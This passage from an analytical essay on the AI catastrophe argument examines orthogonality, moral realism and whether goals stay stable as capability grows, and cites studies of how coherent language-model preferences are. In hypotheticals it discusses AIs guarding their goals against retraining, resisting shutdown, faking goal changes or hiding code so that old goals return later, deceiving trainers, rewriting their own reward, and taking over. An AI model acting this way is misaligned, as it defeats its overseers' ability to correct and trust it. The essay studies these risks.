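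He leaves open whether there will be one very general system, several, or many small, specialised ones. This affects the 100-system calculation. More systems mean more chances for one to have a bad goal, but a system that can do only one narrow job may not be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case it should not be counted among the 100.

### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that goals will converge on intelligence itself. This prediction depends largely on crude goals being a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human concept, into each new theory of physics it develops. It also has to defend itself against rivals that pursue capability directly and don't have to do this translation. In a hard enough competition, the extra work could make it lose to them.

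The essay supports this with human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and that urge grew into a project to map the oldest light in the universe. This is suggestive, but human goals can broaden without converging. One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all, because ants do very well and swarms of simple, fast-copying agents might beat a few clever ones. Someone replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. The essay names results that would count against its view, such as agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beating intelligence-optimising agents in complex environments.

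Even if the essay is right about selection, it doesn't meet the safety condition. An agent that wants more intelligence for its own sake wants computers, energy and materials, some of which people are using. In the comments, the author denies claiming that "a peaceful coexistence is a likely outcome".

The essay's argument also has a timing problem. The essay calls lock-in the "real crux" of the debate. In lock-in, a system with a crude goal might quickly gain total control and then prevent any competition that could replace it. The essay replies that keeping total control is itself a hard intellectual problem, so the pressure to become more intelligent would continue. This may be true over millions of years, but humans could already be dead when the pressure took effect, whether the winner later collapsed or learned to want something better.

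According to the essay, most of the near-term danger will probably come from brittle systems that reflect little but have access to laboratories, money and hacking tools. A commenter added that people are at the mercy of the worst AI in operation as well as the best. This is the same problem as with the 100 independent systems, because long-run selection does not protect anyone from the first system that goes wrong.

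### Why a failure of orthogonality may be bad news

Christiano thinks most plausible failures of the orthogonality thesis would be bad news, although people often treat evidence against the thesis as evidence for safety. He bases this view on several mechanisms he suggested in comments on Arbital. Each makes some goals harder to pursue efficiently than others, and human values are likely to be among the harder ones.

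Competition inside an agent is one mechanism that could make goals converge. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. Keeping them all working toward one overall goal would take constant effort. An agent that wanted only to expand its influence could avoid some of that effort by letting the most competitive processes take over. Goals about the outside world, unlike sensory goals, might also use up a fixed share of an agent's resources.

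The last mechanism is the complexity of the goal. It may be impossible to direct small pieces of behaviour towards a goal unless they contain some information about it. A complicated goal would then take slightly more work to pursue than a simple one. This would favour the paperclip maximiser, because paperclips are easier to describe than human values.

Christiano did not present any of these as the most likely outcome. He thought a small loss of efficiency would be regrettable but far from catastrophic, and guessed that we might lose tenths of a percent of the future. His remark is about what to expect if orthogonality fails, so it isn't evidence that orthogonality will fail. A small handicap for good goals would not make every capable system dangerous. But if the handicap were so severe that only influence-seekers could become highly capable, the real world would be like World B in the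 five-goal example, and careful training could not help.

A critic of the orthogonality thesis has to know how it fails before treating its failure as reassuring. Suppose a reader gives the thesis an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the systems people build will have dangerous goals. If it is false, she thinks that capable systems must all converge on one goal, which has a 75% chance of being dangerous. Her overall probability of dangerous goals is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 23%, more than double the 10% she would estimate if she were certain of the thesis. Her doubts would lower her estimate only if she thought the chance of converging on a safe goal was above 90%.

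## Testing the argument against moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover that killing everyone is wrong and refrain for that reason. This would protect people from every capable machine, including those with careless or malicious makers. The argument from moral realism to safety requires five claims to be true.

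| Link | Claim | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | There are objective moral truths | There is nothing for the machine to discover |
| Knowledge | A superintelligence would know them | It never learns that killing everyone is wrong |
| Motivation | Knowing them motivates | It knows, and doesn't care |
| Priority | That motivation overrides its other goals | It cares a little, but cares more about paperclips |
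| Survival | The truths favour human survival | It does what is right, and people die |

The some-goal premise requires only one possible agent that is dangerous and capable enough. Moral realism therefore refutes the premise only if each link holds for every agent that capable, including any that fall short of superintelligence. Even if a link has an exception, the premise could still be false for some other reason.

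A defender of the catastrophe argument can therefore accept moral realism and reject a later link. Müller and Cannon consider a different defence, which holds that no goal is better than any other and that an AI therefore has no moral facts to discover. They object that its supporters could call extinction a risk only "in my ethics" and could not discuss whether another ethics is better. Häggström considers this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism but still argues about the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

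### Häggström's tall order

Häggström calls the combination of realism, cognitivism and internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three were true, a superintelligence would have to be moral. He uses "cognitivism" to mean that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths, although philosophers usually use the word for the view that moral judgements express beliefs. He uses "internalism" to mean that knowing the truths compels such an agent to act on them, which covers both the motivation link and the priority link.

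He concedes that the Tall Order, if true, would defeat most of his defence of the catastrophe argument. The paperclip maximiser would then probably abandon paperclips for something closer to what morality requires. He doubts that the Tall Order is true, but remarks that the universe would be very benign if it were. Its laws would allow intelligent things to exist and also guarantee that the most intelligent ones worked for the good.

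Some positions lie between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. These paths can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, whereas under the Tall Order they all end at the goal that morality prescribes. But the paths might instead lead to a moderate number of end points, with an agent's starting goal determining which one it reaches. Developers would then have to start each system on a path to a good end point. The some-goal premise would be true if even one of the end points was dangerous.

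### Whether a superintelligence would know moral truths

Supporters of the knowledge link often compare morality with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would presumably know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. If it can learn these things by reasoning, without observation, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it couldn't learn moral truths the same way. Being able to imagine a brilliant machine that sees nothing wrong with turning people into paperclips doesn't show that a superintelligence would be like that, because we can also imagine a brilliant machine that denies evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do so.

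One advocate of this argument gives moral realism a probability of about 85%, the orthogonality thesis about 50%, and AI ending humanity about 8%. If the thesis can be false only because realism is true, these figures imply a probability of about 59% (0.5 ÷ 0.85) that the thesis is false if realism is true. So even an advocate has substantial doubts about the argument's later steps. The advocate adds that if realism is false then nothing matters, so we might as well act as if it were true. That may be a reason for people to ignore the possibility that realism is false, but it would not make a machine behave morally in a world without moral truths.

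Some realists point out a weakness in the comparison with mathematics. Mathematical mistakes tend to lead to contradictions that a careful reasoner can detect, but the belief that only paperclips matter doesn't seem to contradict itself. A machine that began with this belief could weigh evidence perfectly and remove every inconsistency, yet end up with a more coherent version of the same error. The advocate replies that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as make existing beliefs consistent. But the knowledge link requires that reasoning must reveal such truths to every possible mind, and nobody has shown that it must.

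Armstrong leaves moral realism out of his defence of orthogonality because philosophers disagree about both what it means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the question. He hopes that studying artificial systems will show which kinds of agent moral arguments can influence. He observes that nobody expects a cruise missile to call off its detonation because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

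### Strong and conditional internalism

Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation or reason to do it. Externalists deny this and think a person could sincerely judge that she ought to give to charity but feel no inclination to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the main test case, the amoralist, who is apparently rational and strong-willed and seems to make moral judgements but is indifferent to them.

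Strong internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, without exception. The conditional version, as *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* (2014) explains, limits this to people who meet some further condition, such as being fully rational or psychologically normal. Suppose a severely depressed man says that he ought to ring his daughter but feels no urge to do so. Strong internalism implies that he does not really judge that he ought to ring her. Conditional internalism allows that he may sincerely judge this, because his depression has broken the usual connection between judgment and motivation.

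Dung points out that a superintelligence might not meet the condition. A paperclip maximiser is hardly psychologically normal by human standards. Whether it would be fully rational depends on what "fully rational" means. If it includes being moved by moral judgements, the realist still has to show that an agent must be rational in this sense to overpower humanity.

The strong version does not establish the priority link either, because internalists usually require only that a moral judgment bring some motivation. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* notes that a person can genuinely judge that she is required to do something and still be more strongly motivated to do something else. A smoker may sincerely believe that she ought not to smoke near her baby, have some motivation not to, and light a cigarette anyway. A machine with a weak moral motive and a stronger desire for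 paperclips could behave in the same way. Häggström's version, in which knowledge compels action, is much more demanding.

### What philosophers believe

The premises about truth and motivation both have many supporters. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On moral motivation, 41.18% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* shows a similar split among all philosophers who answered the question, with 41.01% for internalism and 39.33% for externalism. In this wider group, 11.69% were undecided and 6.30% found the question too unclear to answer.

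These figures are compatible with anywhere from about 7% to 41% of metaethicists accepting both moral realism and internalism. If the two views were independent, the share would be about 27% (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung warns that moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* reports a correlation of 0.194 between realism and externalism in the 2009 survey, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the relationship were equally strong among metaethicists in 2020, roughly 22% of them would accept both realism and internalism.

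That 22% is also not an estimate of support for the whole chain. The survey included no questions about whether moral motivation overrides every other motive or whether it would affect a machine. Some of the internalists presumably accept only the conditional version. The survey also did not cover scepticism about moral knowledge, though Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates. But a philosopher can believe that people have moral knowledge without believing that every superintelligence would have it. Judging only by expert opinion, the motivation and priority links therefore look weaker than the truth link.

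### Whether the premise depends on Hume

Realists tend to be externalists, perhaps partly because of David Hume's view of motivation. Hume, an eighteenth-century philosopher, held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. A person who believes there is water in the kitchen will go there for it only if she wants a drink. If moral judgements are beliefs, as realists generally think, then on Hume's view they cannot motivate by themselves. A realist who agrees with Hume therefore has a reason to reject internalism.

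Hume's view would also block the step from moral knowledge to moral motivation. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, describes a "motivating belief objection", which holds that moral knowledge would make a superintelligence moral, and notes that the objection fails if Hume was right. But Hume's view is controversial, and the catastrophe argument would be much less secure if it depended on that view.

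Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis does not need it. He thinks the thesis "can draw support from" Hume's view but could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own, and he describes three ways this might happen:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
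- An agent's mind might be so alien that it contains nothing that works like human beliefs and desires.

An agent with overriding desires is an exception to the priority link, and one that never acquires the beliefs is an exception to the knowledge link. The alien mind may not have moral knowledge in any ordinary sense, so we can infer little about it from a theory of how human beliefs motivate. Bostrom needs these possibilities to cover almost every goal. The some-goal premise requires only one of them to hold for one dangerous goal, so it depends on Hume even less than the orthogonality thesis does.

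Müller and Cannon contrast Hume with Immanuel Kant, who held that greater rationality brings better moral insight and better motivation to act on it. They correctly observe that a defender who adds the premise that the AI has no moral motivation no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But this does not count against the catastrophe argument, which can rely on the some-goal premise instead.

### Dung's reply to internalism

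Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument, but denies that a superintelligence that knew every moral truth would therefore want to do what is right. In his view, internalism is a conceptual claim about when we may correctly describe someone as making a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements cause people to do.

Dung explains this with the amoralist. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. Some would say that she uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what other people call obligatory". Others would say that she isn't fully competent with moral words. Dung argues that, in either case, her judgements don't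 count as sincere moral judgements because they don't motivate her, and that this has nothing to do with how intelligent she is.

A superintelligence could be like the professor. It might say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this. It implies that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement when it said that killing was wrong, which Dung describes as "not comforting".

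A similar point applies to promises. If we define a sincere promise as one the speaker intends to keep, then by definition everyone who sincerely promises to repay a loan intends to repay it. But this definition doesn't make lending any safer for banks, because people can still make insincere promises.

Dung's reply works well against internalism as a claim about concepts. Philosophers have to understand internalism this way if they defend it by asking when we would say that somebody holds a moral judgement. But a realist could make the bolder claim that moral truths have a real power to motivate any mind that grasps them, and Häggström's Tall Order seems to require something like this. Dung's reply does not refute this claim, but popular support for internalism is not evidence for it either.

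Another approach is to argue that immoral agents are inconsistent. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must follow a "Principle of Generic Consistency", which requires them to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. A. Kornai starts from this argument in thinking about the morality of AI. But even if Gewirth is right about what consistency requires, an agent can be inconsistent. Many powerful people have held inconsistent principles, so the argument would also have to show that this particular inconsistency prevents an agent from being dangerous.

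### Whether moral understanding is a capability

A realist has a better answer to Dung. If the machine only imitates moral judgement, it doesn't fully understand morality. Understanding morality is a cognitive achievement, and a superintelligence by definition far exceeds people in virtually every cognitive domain. The fluent but indifferent machine would therefore not be a superintelligence.

The some-goal premise concerns agents capable of causing a catastrophe, whether or not they qualify as "superintelligent". An agent might lack full moral understanding and still be able to design a virus or break into a weapons system. So even if this argument succeeds as a claim about the word "superintelligence", which it may, the realist still has to show that lacking full moral understanding would leave an agent too weak to overpower humanity.

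*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that an agent needs moral knowledge to predict people. This responds to Bostrom's suggestion that an agent could be superb at means-ends reasoning but lack some faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. The post accepts that Bostrom may be right about some goals, but not about goals that people would resist.

The post labels this as motivated reasoning and lists several ways it could fail. A machine might pick up implicit knowledge of moral truths by predicting behaviour, but that knowledge may not motivate it. A plan might also be too subtle for people to notice, or so remote that they notice too late, although according to the post, hiding a large plan would itself require understanding people. A note adds that people might hand over the running of society to simpler systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. The superintelligence could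 then take control without having to predict how people would react.

A more basic difficulty is that predicting people requires knowing what they *believe* about morality, which need not be true. A historian can predict when two aristocrats will fight a duel by learning their code of honour, without thinking that honour requires anyone to fight. If the code is mistaken, learning the moral truth instead would make her predictions worse. Part of the post's reply is that human behaviour gave rise to the idea of moral facts. But that shows at most that moral beliefs influence behaviour, and a machine could learn those beliefs as the historian does.

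One way to test the realist's claim is to imagine two machines that make identical predictions and equally good plans, except that one makes sincere moral judgements and the other only imitates them. The realist has to name a task involved in overpowering humanity that the imitator would fail. If there is no such task, sincerity may be a kind of understanding, but it is not a capability in the sense that matters to the catastrophe argument. If there is one, the realist also has to show that every route to a catastrophe involves it. For example, if the task were manipulating people, an agent that couldn't do it might still be able to poison them.

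### If morality favours extinction

Even if every superintelligence did what was right, humanity might not survive. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, so the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A perfectly moral machine would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would convert them too.

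Doing what is right would then itself be a dangerous goal, so moral convergence would cause the catastrophe instead of preventing it. The some-goal premise would be true of every superintelligence, and careful design could not help, because a machine that started with any other goal would end up with the goal of doing what is right.

People would have more choice if hedonistic utilitarianism were true but superintelligent machines did not automatically follow it. For that case, Bostrom suggests turning almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keeping a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, so the preserve would reduce the possible total by only about one part in a hundred billion, but a machine that had to maximise pleasure would convert the preserve too.

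Dung remarks that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Müller and Cannon similarly doubt that "risk" would then be the right word. Both points are reasonable as ways to judge extinction, but neither makes it less likely.

Other moral theories would be safer. If there is an absolute prohibition on killing innocent people, a machine that always obeyed it would not kill them for their atoms. It might still take control of their governments or prevent them from having children if it found no moral objection to doing so. The survival link therefore depends on which moral theory is true, which moral realism alone does not settle.

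## Checking whether goals must stay stable as capability grows

An AI system's goals might change for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Developers retrain systems, a system that rewrites its own code may alter its goals by mistake, and each generation of AI may have different goals from the last. Such changes might leave a gap in the catastrophe argument, because a system that is dangerous while weak may be harmless by the time it is powerful. Goal stability is the persistence of an agent's final goals as it learns, reflects, modifies itself or builds successors. How serious the gap is depends on how much goal stability the argument needs.

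### Three claims about persistence

It is easy to confuse three claims about a system that grows from weak to powerful:

1. The same-goal claim: it has one particular dangerous goal from the start and still has it when it becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. The always-dangerous claim: it has some dangerous goal or other at every stage up to and including that point.
3. The timing claim: it has a dangerous goal once it is powerful enough to act on it.

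| System | Goal while weak | Goal while growing | Goal once powerful | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paperclips | Paperclips | Paperclips | All three |
| B | Paperclips | Grains of sand | Digits of pi | Always-dangerous, timing |
| C | Human welfare | Human welfare | Paperclips | Timing only |
| D | Paperclips | Paperclips | Human welfare | None |

Each claim implies the next, but systems B and C show that the reverse doesn't hold. The timing claim is therefore the weakest, and it is the only one the catastrophe argument needs. System C is as deadly as system A even though its goal was good for people for most of its history, while system D is safe despite having kept a dangerous goal for just as long.

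The some-goal premise concerns an agent that has the capability and the dangerous goal at the same time. Someone who argues only that a catastrophe is possible therefore doesn't need to assume that goals stay stable as capability grows. The goal still has to last long enough for the agent to act on it, which might mean an hour for releasing a virus and years for taking over a country's industry.

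An argument that a catastrophe is likely also needs a link between the goals systems start with and the goals they have later, because evidence about training mostly concerns the starting goals. Goal stability would provide this link, but so would evidence that safe systems often turn dangerous. The paperclip story assumes the same-goal claim, so showing that goals drift casts doubt on the story but not yet on the argument.

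### Why an agent might protect its goals

The main reason to expect stability is that an agent judges a proposed change of goal by its current goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued on these grounds that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, its future self would work against what it now wants. The agent therefore has a reason to resist persuasion and to check any change to its own code for side effects on its goals.

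The Arbital article makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people. Gandhi refuses it because he opposes murder and expects that the pill would lead him to commit it. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to stop valuing paperclips for the same reason. Bostrom thinks the motive to preserve one's goals may be more fundamental than survival for software agents. A program that can copy itself need not care whether one copy is deleted, as long as something with its goals carries on. This motive covers only final goals, and a sensible agent changes its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant.

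Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled this reasoning mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, where each action can also replace the agent's utility function. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to give full marks whatever happens. Suppose the agent would win 60 of its next 100 games by playing properly, and none after the rewrite because it would stop trying. If it judges both futures by its present function, which counts wins, it compares 60 with 0 and leaves the function alone. If it judges each future by the function it would have at the time, it compares 60 with 100 and rewrites the function.

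Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function. For such agents, every optimal policy essentially leaves the goal unchanged. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion by assuming that an agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement.

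The theorem describes one kind of agent and doesn't guarantee that every capable system will be of that kind. But an agent that changes its goal isn't necessarily safe, because the new goal may be more dangerous than the original. Once the chess player has given itself full marks, its only remaining concern is to stop anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues worry about this case, in which an agent replaces its goal with something trivial and then strives only to survive.

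### Where the case for stability runs out

An agent can protect its goals only if it has some idea what they are. Omohundro accepts that an AI's first goals might be implicit in a complicated algorithm. He expects a capable system to work them out and write them down, because it will realise that its future versions need to know what to preserve. That is plausible for a system that already acts consistently. But if a system pursues different goals in different conversations, it has no single standard for approving or rejecting changes, and trying to work out its goals might amount to choosing them.

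People do not always protect their goals. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not like children now. He suggests that the future parent may already want to become a person who cares about somebody in this way, or may want the experience and social role of a parent. Both explanations fit the principle that people judge changes to their goals by the goals they have now, but the principle predicts little if those goals can include becoming someone with different ones.

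The more important limit for present systems is that they do not choose most of the changes to their goals. When developers train a neural network, an algorithm adjusts its parameters to improve its score, and this doesn't require the network's consent. The argument from Gandhi's pill explains why an agent would want to refuse such changes, but the agent may be unable to. Gandhi's principles wouldn't protect him if somebody secretly put the drug in his tea. A system might try to influence its training by behaving as its developers want while keeping its own aims, but to do that it must already have lasting aims, understand how training works, and be good enough at deception to succeed.

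Training may easily change a system's goals early in its development, but its goals may become very stable later if it gains control over its own code. For the timing claim, it is enough that a system happens to have a dangerous goal when it becomes able to protect one, even if years of retraining have changed its original goal.

### When changing a goal pays

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes choose to give that goal up. Omohundro lists three odd cases. An agent might want its stored utility function to have a certain content, delete rarely used parts of it to save memory, or adopt a costly desire for revenge and show it to its enemies to deter attacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this last idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* and think such situations could be very common.

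Miller and colleagues argue that a paperclip maximiser may get more paperclips by changing its goal than by keeping the goal and changing only its other behaviour, because other agents respond to the change of goal. Their conditions are that the agent expects the change to serve its old goal better, that it cares how others will treat it, and that others can at least partly observe its goal.

Häggström's bargain meets all these conditions. A captured paperclip maximiser agrees to preserve ecosystems in return for a heap of paperclips the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The captor can read the maximiser's source code, so pretending to convert would not work. Häggström adds that the maximiser would accept under causal and evidential decision theory, the two classical theories of rational choice. It would apparently refuse under functional decision theory, which is newer and controversial.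 That theory is designed partly to protect agents from blackmail, on the idea that nobody gains by threatening an agent known never to give in.

Miller and colleagues also describe a scenario that is more hopeful for humans. The programmers of a paperclip maximiser with roughly human intelligence begin to fear it and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. It later extends its concern to all of humanity, so that it no longer wants to overpower everyone by the time it is able to.

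This would make the timing claim false, but only because the programmers could check the machine's goals while it was still weak. The machine in the story considered faking the change but decided it would probably be caught. A machine with less astute programmers might have faked it, or made a real change and hidden a program that would later restore the old goal. Miller and colleagues also think that an agent that quickly became more powerful than all others would probably not change its utility function, since it would not need anyone's trust. They write that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about risk.

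Bargains can also make a safe agent dangerous. If a benevolent AI met a stronger paperclip maximiser that threatened to kill everyone unless the AI adopted its goal, and promised to spare a million people if the AI did, adopting that goal might be the benevolent choice.

A series of sensible changes can even turn a goal into its opposite. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose fighting would leave 40 units of each product, and adopting the third AI's goal would leave 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Fighting scores 40 under the shared goal and switching scores 50, so they switch. The former paperclip maximiser approved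 of both changes when it made them, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

It could have prevented this by including in its first new goal a refusal to make later changes that were bad for paperclips, but the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it. An agent that depends on others may therefore have to choose between securing their cooperation and protecting its own goal in the long term.

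### A line of systems with two states

A simple model shows how goal instability affects the risk. Suppose each generation of an AI system either has a dangerous goal or is safe. From one generation to the next, a dangerous system becomes safe with probability 0.05, and a safe one becomes dangerous with probability 0.01. These probabilities are invented, and the model assumes they never change.

If p is the probability that the current generation is dangerous, the probability for the next is 0.95p + 0.01(1 − p), or 0.94p + 0.01. The probability stops changing when p = 0.01/0.06, or one sixth. In the long run, one sixth of such lines are dangerous at any given time, however they began.

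| | Line starts dangerous | Line starts safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same through ten generations | 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 | 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90 |
| Changes at least once in ten | About 0.40 | About 0.10 |
| Is dangerous after ten | About 0.62 | About 0.08 |
| Is dangerous in the long run | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Suppose a dangerous line also has a 0.10 chance in each generation of switching from one dangerous goal to another, which leaves a 0.85 chance of keeping the same one. If the line becomes powerful at the tenth generation, the same-goal claim has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 0.20, and the always-dangerous claim has a probability of about 0.60. The timing claim has a slightly higher probability, about 0.62, because a few lines become safe and then turn dangerous again. Estimating the risk from the same-goal claim would therefore give less than a third of the correct value.

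Whether instability helps or harms depends on how many lines start out dangerous. If half do, the dangerous share falls to about 35% after ten generations, whereas perfectly stable goals would have kept it at 50%. If only 2% do, the share rises to about 9% over the same period. So the better developers are at giving systems good goals initially, the more likely drift is to make things worse. If the two probabilities of change were swapped, the long-run share would be five sixths, and drift would increase the danger whenever the starting share was below that.

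Real goals may not keep drifting at a constant rate. Suppose that from the fifth generation onwards a system can protect its goals perfectly. Each line then keeps the goals it has at that point. About 78% of the lines that started dangerous would be dangerous, as would about 4% of those that started safe. Developers would have until the fifth generation to correct a bad goal, and after that even a small mistake would be permanent.

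### What safety needs and what a takeover needs

The timing claim is true if there is even one time at which a system is powerful enough and has a dangerous goal it can act on. Safety requires its denial, which is a claim about every such time. Let T be the set of times at which the system could cause a catastrophe, and let D(t) mean that its goal at time t is dangerous. The two claims are then:

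Danger: ∃t ∈ T, D(t)

Safety: ∀t ∈ T, ¬D(t)

Good goals therefore have to persist for as long as the system is powerful, because holding a dangerous goal even briefly could be enough for catastrophe. In the two-state model, a line that is safe when it becomes powerful has about a 63% chance of turning dangerous at least once in the next hundred generations. This is the same as the chance that at least one of 100 independent systems is dangerous when each is safe with probability 0.99. Most lines that turn dangerous would become safe again if they lasted long enough, but they could kill everyone before then.

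For this reason, the argument for goal stability is at least as useful to people who want safe AI as to those who predict disaster. Gandhi refuses the pill because his goals are good. A powerful AI that cared about people would have the same reason to keep doing so, and might also guard against other systems whose goals had changed. Developers would be worse off if they could give an AI good goals but couldn't make them last.

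A critic could reply that very unstable goals would make a takeover impossible. Overpowering humanity would probably take a long plan, and a system whose goal changed every few minutes would never finish one. Suppose a plan has five stages and fails if the goal changes during any of them. If the goal has a 95% chance of lasting through each stage, the plan has about a 77% chance of surviving (0.95^5). If the goal has only a 50% chance, the plan's chance drops to about 3%. An agent that expected to lose its goal next week would also have little reason to gather resources it could not use until next year.

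This reply is right about extreme instability, with two qualifications. Resources gathered for one goal are useful for others, so an agent that switched from making paperclips to calculating pi could keep using the computers it already had. More importantly, goals can change between versions of a system but stay stable within each one. If every new version had a different goal but kept it for a year, each could still pursue a year-long plan. The reply needs evidence that goals don't last within the life of a single system.

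### Preferences that become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is:

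P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

Larger models were more coherent by several measures. They less often had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had given the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

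Mazeika and colleagues also looked for a motive like the one Omohundro described. They asked models to rate futures in which their preferences between pairs of outcomes were reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversing their stronger preferences. The argument for goal stability predicts this result, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. A model could also have learned from human writing that people dislike the idea of losing their values.

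These results concern preferences that models state when asked, and coherent answers may not guide action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject, but behavioural experiments showed a gap between these utilities and what the models did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes another study of models' actual choices, which found only moderate coherence. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's deployment context also reshapes its preferences.

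Coherent preferences can still change. A model can rank 500 outcomes without contradiction and then rank them differently after its next round of training. The coherence experiments do weaken the view that language models have nothing like goals to preserve, and they suggest that scale alone does not weaken these preferences.

### Errors that become less coherent

A study from 2026 seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into two parts:

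Error = bias² + variance

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has bias, and one that gives the same person a different reading each time has variance. The researchers defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each.

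The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the pattern was not just due to harder questions taking longer. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy.

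Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps. They expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

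Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. The large model's incoherence is 50%, compared with the small model's 25%, but its variance is half the small model's and its total error is a quarter. It would be better than the small model at carrying out a long plan, so a rise in incoherence doesn't necessarily support the critic who says that a takeover requires steadier goals than AI will have.

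The tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They say they would worry about bias from a faulty objective coming to dominate as models improve if training rewarded the wrong thing. That case matters most to the catastrophe argument. The researchers also found that averaging many attempts reduces variance, though an agent acting in the world often can't undo a bad step and try again.

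### Keeping an assigned goal

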